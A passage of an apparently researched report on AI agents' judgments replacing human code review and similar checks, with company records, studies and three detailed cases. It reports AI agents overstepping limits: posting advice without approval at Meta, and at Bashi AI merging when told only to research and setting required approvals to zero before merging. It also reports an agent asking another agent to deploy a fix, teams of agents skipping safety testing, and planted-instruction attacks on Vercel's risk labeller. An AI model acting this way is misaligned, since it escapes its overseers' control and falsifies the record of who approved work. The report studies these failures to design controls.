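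| Collection of tasks | Failed Fara-7B runs accepted | Failed GPT-5 runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | 25% | 49% |

The verifiers accepted more of the failed runs when the agent was GPT-5. At least two of the verifiers ran on OpenAI models, so they may have favoured a model from the same company. A simpler explanation is that a capable agent fails less obviously, for example by completing nine steps correctly and getting the tenth wrong. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it relies on another AI verifier to decide which runs had failed.

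Either explanation would matter to a company that upgrades its coding agent but keeps the same reviewer. The new agent would probably make fewer mistakes, but the reviewer might miss a larger share of them. On two of the three collections, the share missed roughly doubled. If that happened while the number of mistakes fell by half, as many would get through as before.

TASTE could not test for self-preference, where a model favours its own work over another model's, because one model wrote every proposal. A direct test would have several models judge their own and each other's work, with people deciding which items are faulty. The faults would also need to be equally hard to spot whichever model made them. Otherwise, a model could seem to favour its own work merely because its mistakes are subtle.

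### Less checking in a team

A single judge's test results also apply to its real work only if it tries as hard there as it does in the test. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks in which the work could cause harm. Agents in teams tested for problems less often and were less likely to fix a harm once they had discovered it.

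Each agent in a team can assume that another will act, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility* when people do it. The other agents can then treat one agent's silence as clearance. For example, a coding agent may skip testing the refund code because it expects a reviewer to test it, while the reviewer skips the test because it expects the coding agent to have done it. The code then goes untested even though neither agent said it was safe.

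Single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on the researchers' safety measure. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether agents had tested for a problem, discovered it and fixed it, the gap shrank by 84 per cent to 0.039 and was no longer statistically significant. This fits their explanation, but supports it less strongly than the size of the reduction might imply. Fixing a harm almost by definition makes the result safer, so adjusting for fixes was bound to remove much of the gap, regardless of why agents in teams fixed less.

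Their experiments with remedies are more persuasive because they changed how the team worked. Making one agent responsible for safety raised the team's score by 0.264, slightly more than the gap between teams and single agents, and brought testing and fixing back to about the level of an agent working alone. A written safety document helped modestly but did not restore this checking. The researchers infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Combining the safety lead with the document raised the score most, by 0.318.

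## Records and surveys of AI review in use

Several companies let an AI model's judgment replace a human reviewer on live code, and some have published the results. Their records cover real work done under ordinary time pressure, unlike tests with planted faults. But nobody knows in advance which real changes are faulty, so the companies count problems that surface later, mostly *reverts*, in which someone undoes a merged change.

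### A model that decides whether a person looks

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that holds the web-hosting company's marketing site, documentation and customer dashboards. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Each one used to need human approval, and the average wait to merge was 29 hours. Reviewers approved more than half without a comment, and 18 per cent in under five minutes.

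Google's Gemini, an AI model, now sorts the pull requests first. Software removes invisible characters that could hide instructions, then sends the model the title, the description and the changed lines. The model quotes the relevant lines, gives its reasoning, lists the changes and then labels the risk high or low. Changes to payments, logins, security, infrastructure or data integrity should be labeled high, while styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off should be labeled low.

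Vercel's agent approves pull requests labeled "low" risk, which can then merge without a human reviewer. If the label is "high", the agent posts a warning and a person must approve. Some fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, certain protected files always need a human reviewer, and first-time contributors never get automatic approval.

The model has no tools, so it can't edit files, run code or call other programs. Its answer can lead only to an approval or a warning, but that answer determines whether anyone has to review a change before it goes live.

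An attacker who could control the model's risk label would use it on a dangerous change, which the software would then approve as low risk. Vercel argues that even a fully compromised model could not do serious harm, because the worst outcome would be the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request, but this assumes that the label is correct. Taking away the model's tools does not help against this attack, because it needs only the label. The fixed rules limit the attack, and Vercel regularly tests the model against three kinds of planted instruction.

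The model also defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. If it crashes or returns an invalid answer, the pull request goes to a person, but if it overlooks a danger, the pull request is approved. Mara's change would probably get a "high" label because it concerns refunds, but a change to a shared timeout setting could cause the same double payments without mentioning refunds.

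Vercel tuned the model to err toward labelling changes "high" risk, because an unnecessary "high" label adds only one review. The model labels 93 per cent of data-integrity changes and 92 per cent of security changes as high risk. It labels the remaining 7 and 8 per cent "low", although Vercel's policy requires people to review all such changes. Some of these may still go to a person because they touch protected files.

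### What zero reverts can establish

During Vercel's experiment, 671 low-risk changes merged without review, and none were reverted. Another 513 low-risk changes were reviewed although review was no longer required, and two of those (0.39 per cent) were reverted. The agent now merges 58 per cent of all pull requests in the repository without a human reviewer.

The true revert rate could be above zero even though none of the 671 changes was reverted. Vercel puts the upper end of its 95 per cent interval at about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, about four reverts would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 2 per cent. Changes that skipped review could therefore have been less likely to be reverted than reviewed changes, equally likely, or up to about one and a half times as likely.

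If the unreviewed changes had the same 0.39 per cent rate as the reviewed ones, zero reverts would still occur about 7 per cent of the time:

(1 − 2/513)^671 ≈ 0.07

Even that treats 0.39 per cent as exact, although it is based on two reverts. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence against a large increase in reverts, but it can't show whether review prevented a few.

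Developers chose which changes to have reviewed, so the reviewed changes that Vercel calls a control group were not a random sample. Developers may have requested reviews for changes that worried them, which would make the reviewed group riskier from the start. Some teams also wanted reviews for collaboration and sharing knowledge. A fairer test would randomly assign low-risk changes to be reviewed or not.

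A revert also happens only if someone notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. A wrong instruction in the documentation could mislead readers for months without causing a revert. Vercel's figures therefore put an upper limit on reverts but not on wrong clearances.

The figures suggest that many of the old reviews achieved little. Vercel calls compulsory review "theater" because 52 per cent of reviews produced nothing, but a careful reviewer who finds no fault may also leave no comment. Better evidence is that reviewers formally requested changes on only 0.9 per cent of low-risk pull requests. If reviewers seldom object to these pull requests, dropping the requirement to review them probably does little harm.

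One faulty change caused an incident during the experiment. It altered how the site redirects visitors. The model correctly labelled it high risk and the company's gate worked as designed, but the person who reviewed the change approved and merged it. This case shows that a reviewer can miss a fault even when the model has flagged the change, though one case doesn't show how often that happens.

Skipping some reviews may have improved the remaining ones. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent, though the warnings themselves may have prompted some of those concerns. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped barely fell, from 12.4 to 11.9 per cent, despite the lighter workload.

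### Comparisons that flatter the agent

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a stricter reviewer in use at the company, which makes customer-service software. Separate agents check whether a change is well described, matches its description, is logically correct and is safe. The system does not approve large changes, which gives developers a reason to split their work into small ones. It approves more than 19 per cent of pull requests with no human reviewer.

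Intercom's pilot covered just over 100 pull requests, none of which were reverted. In the first four weeks of a wider release, AI wrote, reviewed and approved 497 more. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, which makes marketing software.

The same calculation as for Vercel shows how much each of these zeros can rule out.

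| Company | Changes approved by AI | What the company counted | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom, pilot | About 100 | No reverts | 3.7% |
| Customer.io | About 500 | No production incidents | 0.8% |
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.6% |

Intercom reports reverting AI-written code less often than human-written code. For backend code, which runs on the company's servers, the revert rate was 0.53 per cent for AI-written code and 5.39 per cent for human-written code. For code that runs in users' browsers, the rates were 0.22 and 2.00 per cent.

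Intercom presents these figures as evidence for its automated approval, but they compare code by who wrote it, not who reviewed it. Agents drive more than 93 per cent of Intercom's pull requests, and only about 19 per cent get automatic approval. If both percentages cover the same period, people must have approved roughly four-fifths of the agent-driven changes, so the low revert rate for AI-written code mostly reflects human approvals.

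Nobody assigned the work to agents or people at random, either. When agents do more than 90% of it, the changes people still write may be the difficult ones, such as emergency repairs or work on old code. A fair comparison would at least match changes by size, type and the part of the code they touch.

Intercom also doesn't say what it means by "revert rate". It could be the share of changes that someone later undoes, or the share of changes that themselves undo an earlier one. The second measure would make people look worse if they usually do the undoing. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests labelled as AI-written at an unnamed software company were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts themselves, after adjusting for author, month and size. The AI-labelled pull requests may also have been safer changes.

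According to Scanlan's talk *How Building with AI Can Double the Throughput of Your Engineering Team* (2026), Intercom ran its approving agents on past changes and had people label the results before trusting the agents. Error rates from those tests would be better evidence of how often the agents wrongly clear changes than a comparison of authors.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which combines fixed rules, a statistical risk score, an AI reviewer and automated tests. The AI reviewer can accept a change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. RADAR examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it examined had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

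The numbers are too large for the difference to be chance, but selection can explain it. Meta built the risk score to predict which changes will cause incidents, and RADAR takes the changes with low scores, so those changes should cause fewer incidents whether or not anyone reviews them. The comparison shows that Meta can identify safer changes. To measure what it lost by not having people review them, Meta would have to compare them with equally safe changes that people did review.

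Adams and colleagues report that experts at Meta examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If the experts were right, the missing reviews led to no additional incidents, although such judgments are hard to make fairly in hindsight. Adams and colleagues also point out that people may fix some faults without recording an incident.

He et al. studied 196,212 pull requests across a whole company from January 2024 to April 2026, as automated review spread. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Reverts did not rise as a share of all changes, and in the weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

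This company dropped a great deal of human checking without measurable loss. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measures, reverts and quick fixes, were coarse because they miss slow damage to the code and faults that stay hidden. Reviewers' workloads also doubled, so they had less time to look for faults.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

Company records of this kind show how much review takes place, but not whether a person checks less carefully after months of reviewing agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this in public GitHub projects. They took 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and put each person's reviews in order.

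| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments fell by 22 per cent, and approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points when only the beginning and end of the record are compared. When Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period, approvals rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Approval rates rose for 52 per cent of reviewers, fell for 28 per cent and stayed the same for the rest.

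Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, in which people inspect agents' code less after a run of good experiences. In support, they compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of agent-written pull requests and 37.8 per cent of human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about 10 points below the rate for agent-written ones, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

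Better code could also explain why approvals rose and comments fell, even if reviewers read every line as carefully as before. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and the projects may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues reply that pull requests did not get smaller and that the same reviewers became more approving of several different agents. But size is a poor measure of quality, and several agents could have improved at once. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

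They also tried to separate experience from the passage of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer with enough varied data. More experience was associated with more approvals for 65 per cent of these reviewers, and later dates were for 46 per cent. This favours experience as the explanation, but experience and date rise together for every reviewer, and half of the 400 people had 17 reviews or fewer, so the models can't separate the two reliably.

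The comparison with human-written code has a similar weakness. If agents took over the easy tasks, people would be left with the harder changes, and approvals of human-written code would fall for that reason alone. The comparison also covers whole groups of reviewers month by month rather than tracking individuals, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent-written changes in both the earlier and later months.

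The rise in the approval rate may also reflect how GitHub records reviews. A review can approve, request changes or only comment. Comment-only reviews fell from about 61 per cent of reviews in the first tenth to 52 per cent in the last, which accounts for nearly 9 of the 14.5 points. Suppose a reviewer used to comment twice before approving and now comments once because she has learned to give the agent clearer instructions. Her approval rate rises from 33 to 50 per cent, although she may be checking just as carefully.

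Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, make this more plausible. They studied the same collection of pull requests and found that people involved with AI-written changes are often steering the agent rather than evaluating the code independently. They also found that most AI-written pull requests received no review at all, so Yu and colleagues' 400 regular reviewers may not be typical.

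Yu and colleagues rely most on the finding that reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.556). They argue that people who had only learned to trust good code would approve more but still inspect just as closely. But part of this correlation is automatic, because a review that only comments will usually contain more comments than an approval. People may also sensibly inspect less when faults become rarer, as the financial reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* did when errors were rare enough.

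The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer while reviewers spent less time reading them, but their data do not separate waiting time from reading time. A growing backlog could explain the rise and could make reviewers hurry, but the rise does not show that reviewers hurried.

Other records, by contrast, show people reviewing AI-written code about as much as human-written code, or more. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8 per cent more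 rounds of review on AI-written code. He and colleagues found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable others.

These results don't rule out habituation, because more changes can receive a review while each review becomes more superficial. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1 per cent of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise it gets less.

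The study therefore shows that experienced reviewers approved more and commented less, but not why. None of these records measures the share of faults that reviewers catch. For faults of the same difficulty, habituation would lower that share, whereas better code or clearer instructions would leave it unchanged.

### What developers say about their own reviewing

Surveys can capture what GitHub doesn't record, such as whether a reviewer skimmed. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

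Among developers who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47 per cent said they now review less thoroughly than they would like more often than before, and 19 per cent said they do so less often. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42 per cent and eased for 13 per cent. These answers fit Yu and colleagues' explanation, but they suggest that many reviewers know their reviews are not thorough enough, whereas habituation in the usual sense would happen without their noticing.

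Of the developers asked, 78 per cent said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 per cent said it had made them worse. Yet 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54 per cent said AI comments missed important issues at least that often. Developers reported useful remedies for the other main problems with AI review, such as wordy or inaccurate comments, but none for relying on it too much.

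Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the most overloaded people are the most likely to try it. Only 9 per cent of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

People can report their workload, their worries and what their team requires more reliably than the faults they missed, because they don't know about those faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of missed defects than their confidence, so the answers about less thorough reviewing deserve some weight. Answers about whether AI improved the quality of a review deserve less weight.

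Stated attitudes can also differ from behaviour. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they start with less trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. The survey did not examine their actual reviews, and a reviewer can distrust agents in general but still approve a particular change without reading much of it, so the result doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues' findings.

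LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe about company practice, of whom 325 finished the survey (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stood to gain from findings that human reviewers can't keep up.

Forty-seven per cent said their organisation relies on agents to review code that the same agents wrote, but 82 per cent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. Both can be true if a person reads the code after the agent has judged it, as Tomas was supposed to. But manual reviews vary in depth. When asked how well they understand AI-written code, 58 per cent said they grasp its intent but not every detail, and 11 per cent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

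Seventy-four per cent of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That protects against false alarms but not against faults the tool misses, since those raise no flag. Only 22 per cent said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, so most of the others would have little more than impressions of how often their reviewers, human or AI, miss a fault.

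## Three cases where advice became a decision

Company records include counts of changes and reverts, but they seldom show how an agent's opinion settled a particular matter. Three cases show this in more detail: a Meta employee followed an agent's advice, a start-up's merge rule counted approvals that agents had submitted, and a bank relied on a credit score when it refused a loan.

### Advice on Meta's internal forum

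In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information, which saw Meta's incident report, the agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee who had asked followed the flawed advice, as ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* recounts. For about two hours, Meta staff could open sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see.

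Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

The incident involved two failures, which headlines about a "rogue" agent treat as one. First, the agent posted without approval, a write action beyond what the engineer had allowed. The post itself exposed no data. The exposure came when the employee acted on the agent's flawed advice, using the employee's own permissions. The unapproved post would have been a minor breach of the rules if the advice had been right. Even if the engineer had read and approved the flawed answer, the employee could still have followed it.

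An approval prompt would therefore have prevented the exposure only if the engineer had rejected the post, most likely after spotting the mistake. But the engineer had asked an agent to analyse the question and may not have known the answer.

The agent's answer was advice, not strictly a clearance, but the employee seems to have treated it as if someone had already checked it. This is close to what Skitka calls a commission error. The Decoder reports that the post was labeled as AI-generated. The label didn't prevent the mistake, though one incident can't show how often such labels help.

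Meta replied that a person could have given the same advice. That is true, and if a colleague's mistaken post could have exposed the same data, restricting only the agent would have left the weakness in place. Meta needed a check between the advice and the change, whoever wrote the advice. An agent can also answer far more questions than any colleague, so it can give many more wrong answers even if its error rate is no higher than a person's.

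Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". Kairinos has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the description fits the reported facts. ITPro doesn't say whether a second person had to approve the employee's change. Either that person also missed the problem, or no second approval was required, in which case a rule requiring it for any change that opens user data to more staff would have applied.

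### Approvals through the technical lead's account

At Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, the agents' judgments went to GitHub's merge rule. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, audited the 786 pull requests the company merged in its first twelve weeks of development.

The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a firm protects its clients' data. The SOC 2 criteria call for firms to authorise, test and approve changes. They don't require a second person to review every change, but the company chose to use such reviews as its evidence.

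Its rule allowed a change into the main branch, the shared version of the product's code, only after an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. If anyone added code after the approval, GitHub cancelled the approval and required a new one.

The engineering team had three people. Manji, the technical lead, directed many Claude Code sessions at once, and they all used Manji's GitHub account because no agent had its own. One session reviewed the two engineers' pull requests and approved them through that account, usually with a script that did so only if all the tests had passed on the exact version under review. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji. Since an engineer's account had opened the pull request, the approval satisfied the rule.

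Manji used a program to test whether the rule had worked, rather than relying on GitHub's enforcement of it. For each merge, the program looked for an approval that another account had given before the merge, on the final version of the code. It ignored approvals that GitHub had cancelled or whose reviewer had later changed their verdict. It also checked that the latest run of the required tests on that version had finished successfully before the merge.

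GitHub's records show which account approved a change, but not whether a person or an agent was using the account. Manji therefore searched the saved transcripts of about 2,200 agent sessions for commands that approve or merge a pull request, then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it. The event had to come within ten minutes of a direct command, or within four hours of a script that waits for tests. Manji checked 30 random matches by hand. All 15 approvals and 14 of the 15 merges were correct. An agent had also performed the remaining merge, but with a different command.

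Before the company enforced its rule, only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions, mostly because nobody other than the author had approved the change. From 3 to 16 October 2026, while enforcement stayed on, all 263 merges into the main branch met both. But for 71 of the 263 (27 per cent), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. These counts exclude routine updates by a bot.

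| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | Another engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, with markers of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, without such markers | 14 |
| Total | | 263 |

In the 57 cases with markers, one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub recorded one person checking another's work.

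### What the 71 approvals can establish

Manji calls those changes "71 approvals whose decider cannot be established" and warns against concluding that no person decided on them. Sometimes Manji had made the decision and a session passed it on. At other times, Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to review the code critically. Both produced the same record, and Manji kept no note of which was which, so the number of changes that no person judged could be anywhere from zero to 71.

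The other 192 merges are not proof of human review either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. This is a human check of what the agents found, but Manji points out that a person who works this way may share the agents' blind spots.

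Manji doesn't report whether the 71 changes contained more faults than the others, so the audit shows a gap in the evidence but not that the gap did any harm. An auditor would still have reason to care, because 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product by mid-October, and Manji expects an auditor to read their approvals as the technical lead's own. No auditor has assessed them yet. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and used Claude to help analyse the data, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

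The clearest loss of meaning happened just after the audit period, so it is not among the 263 merges. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The company first had to fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them separately.

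A person reading the engineer's review could have seen both the approval and the condition attached to it, but the merge rule counts only the approval. The engineer could have used GitHub's option to request changes, which is where Manji recommends that reviewers put their conditions.

Code can also change after it is approved and still be merged on the old approval. On 14 October, an agent had to combine eight linked pull requests, each built on the one below. It merged the upper seven into working branches in 58 seconds, and six of those had changed since they were approved. This broke no rule, because the company's rule didn't cover working branches, and an engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main branch. But the combined change covered 1,325 lines in 56 files, and it is impossible to tell from the approval whether the engineer read them as closely as the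 separate parts.

Manji's audit also includes a machine clearance that was wrong. On 1 October, while enforcement was off, a merge script read a summary of the test results instead of the required test itself. It recorded four changes as passing. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the changes may have been sound. The company corrected the script to read the required test.

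Restricting write actions would have prevented two other incidents. In August, an agent instructed only to research and report merged two pull requests. On 29 September, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later.

The 71 approvals are a mixed case, because submitting an approval is a write action whose only purpose is to record a judgment. If agents had used separate accounts and only people's approvals had counted, a person would have had to submit each one. But Manji could still have clicked Approve after reading only an agent's review, much as Tomas did with Mara's refund code.

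### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, cited trade secrecy when OQ asked for the details of her score, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. A company whose agent only comments on pull requests could defend itself the same way.

In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the CJEU explained why that defence failed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies under three conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

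The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effect on the person depended on what the bank did with the score, and the German court had found that banks nearly always followed a poor score. When the score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself the decision.

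The CJEU thus asked whether the score was automated and whether its consequences were significant. On this reasoning, the score could still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signed the refusal, provided the employee drew strongly on the score. The CJEU rejected the narrower reading, which treated the score as only a preparatory act, because companies could then avoid the law by splitting a decision between two firms.

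Such a decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The agency must also give meaningful information about the logic behind the score. These duties fall on the firm that produced the score, even though another firm acted on it.

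### Proving that someone relied on it

The ruling left national courts to establish, case by case, how much a lender had relied on a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts soon disagreed about who had to prove this reliance. In April 2025, a regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score determined lenders' decisions, partly because they paid for it, and required SCHUFA to show otherwise. Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific evidence that the score had decided the individual case. They pointed out that lenders must also consider factors such as income and assets.

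OQ's case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. She had applied for a 5,000-euro loan. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, which the lender, TeamBank, classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA held no record of missed payments. TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many. The court still found TeamBank's reliance on the score sufficient, because it requested a score for every application and used a scoring model built for this type of loan.

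Under the Wiesbaden court's ruling, SCHUFA must explain which of OQ's data it used, rank them by their influence on the score and say how changes to them would have altered the result. She could use that information to find and challenge an error. The court did not make SCHUFA publish its formula.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question on 21 October 2026. It overturned the judgments in four other cases and sent them back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the decisive question is whether a company's decision about a contract depends largely on the score. SCHUFA need not provide more information in these four cases for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position in proving their claims (Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026). *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it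 hurts"; Hubrig, 2026) argues that the rulings set a dangerous course.

The 2023 test still stands, but a person who invokes it may have to show how someone else reached a decision. A high rate of agreement is suggestive at best. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score, or it may be reaching the same answer from their income and debts. If Tomas approves 98 per cent of the changes the agent calls ready, he may be deferring to the agent, or nearly all of those changes may be sound. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to keep the score in a supporting role to document how much weight they gave it and what else they considered. Few GitHub approval records contain this information.

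The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between preparing a decision and influencing it. Article 6(3) exempts some AI systems in sensitive fields from the "high-risk" category, for example those that perform only a preparatory task for an assessment. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, so an AI system that calculates credit scores as SCHUFA does would remain high-risk. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the systems give recommendations. Awareness may not be enough, since people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most silent defects despite a warning that the automatic checks were limited. The duties for the listed high-risk uses, which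 include credit assessment but not ordinary code review, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date.

### What a write restriction would have changed

| | Meta | Bashi AI | SCHUFA |
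|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what relied on the judgment | An employee | GitHub's merge rule | A bank |
| What they did because of it | Followed technical advice that exposed data | Allowed merges | Refused a loan |
| What was missing | A test of the advice before anyone applied it | Proof that a person had decided | An explanation that OQ could use to find errors |
| Effect of restricting the adviser's write actions | Would have blocked the post, but not the same advice passed on by the engineer | Would have blocked agents' approvals, but not people's reliance on agents' reviews | None, because SCHUFA only supplied a score |

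A write restriction would have helped most at Bashi AI, where agents could approve and merge changes and suspend the rule meant to control them. At Meta, it would have blocked the post, which might have been enough if the engineer had then ignored the agent's answer. It would have made no difference to OQ, because the bank wanted SCHUFA's opinion and paid for it.

Restricting what the adviser can change also provides none of the missing checks, which different people would have to supply. Meta could have required a test or a second approval before an employee opened data to more staff. Bashi AI needed a record that an agent could not create by itself. OQ needed information from SCHUFA and a bank willing to reconsider its refusal if the score turned out to be wrong.

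None of the cases clearly shows a wrong clearance leading to harm. Meta's agent gave wrong advice, but the company found no misuse of the exposed data. Manji did not show that any of the 71 changes was faulty. The Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had explained OQ's score inadequately, not that the score was wrong. The cases show that an opinion can take effect through someone else's authority, but not how often this leads to harm.

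The three cases also differ in how much evidence survived. Meta had an incident to investigate, and OQ had a refusal to contest. At Bashi AI, every merge in question had met the rule, and Manji discovered the 71 approvals only by searching the agents' transcripts before Claude Code deleted them, which it does after about 30 days.

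## Controls that apply before a clearance takes effect

Manji audited Bashi AI's approvals after the changes had merged, but a company can do much of this work earlier. It can find out which checks its agents' judgments replace, then set conditions that a clearance must meet before anyone relies on it.

### Listing the checks that people would skip

The company first lists everything its agents produce that someone might read, including comments, ratings, labels and messages to other agents. For each output, it asks who might believe it, which check they would then skip, and what harm a wrong clearance would cause.

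| Agent's output | Check it could replace | Who would skip the check | Cost if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Looks ready" on a pull request | Reading the changed files | Tomas | Customers receive refunds twice |
| No comments on a pull request | Reading the changed files | Any hurried reviewer | The same |
| "Low risk" rating | Trial release to a few customers | The release program | Every customer gets the fault at once |
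| "Duplicate" label on a complaint | Investigating the complaint | The support team | A fault continues unnoticed |
| "Supplier verified" in a message | Checking the bank details | A purchasing agent | A payment goes to the wrong account |

Programs that use an agent's label or rating are easier to find than people who do, because the company can search its scripts for the programs but has to ask the people. Manji's audit at Bashi AI recommends periodically asking reviewers what they read and what they rely on. One engineer there relied on agents and automatic tests to do the line-by-line reading and to check that nothing had changed since the last approval, which a list of the agents' permissions would not have shown.

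The list must also include other agents. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an incident-response agent that could read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the fix.

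The company can then estimate what it would lose by skipping each check:

expected loss = cleared items × share that are faulty × share of those faults the check would have caught × cost of a fault

The figures below are invented. They are based on a reviewer who costs €60 an hour and spends 10 minutes reviewing a change to a help page and 30 minutes reviewing a change to the refund code.

| | Help pages | Refund code |
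|---|---|---|
| Changes cleared per month | 300 | 10 |
| Share that are faulty | 1% | 1% |
| Share of faults reviewers would catch | 60% | 60% |
| Cost of each fault | €50 | €40,000 |
| Expected loss without review | €90 | €2,400 |
| Cost of review | €3,000 | €300 |

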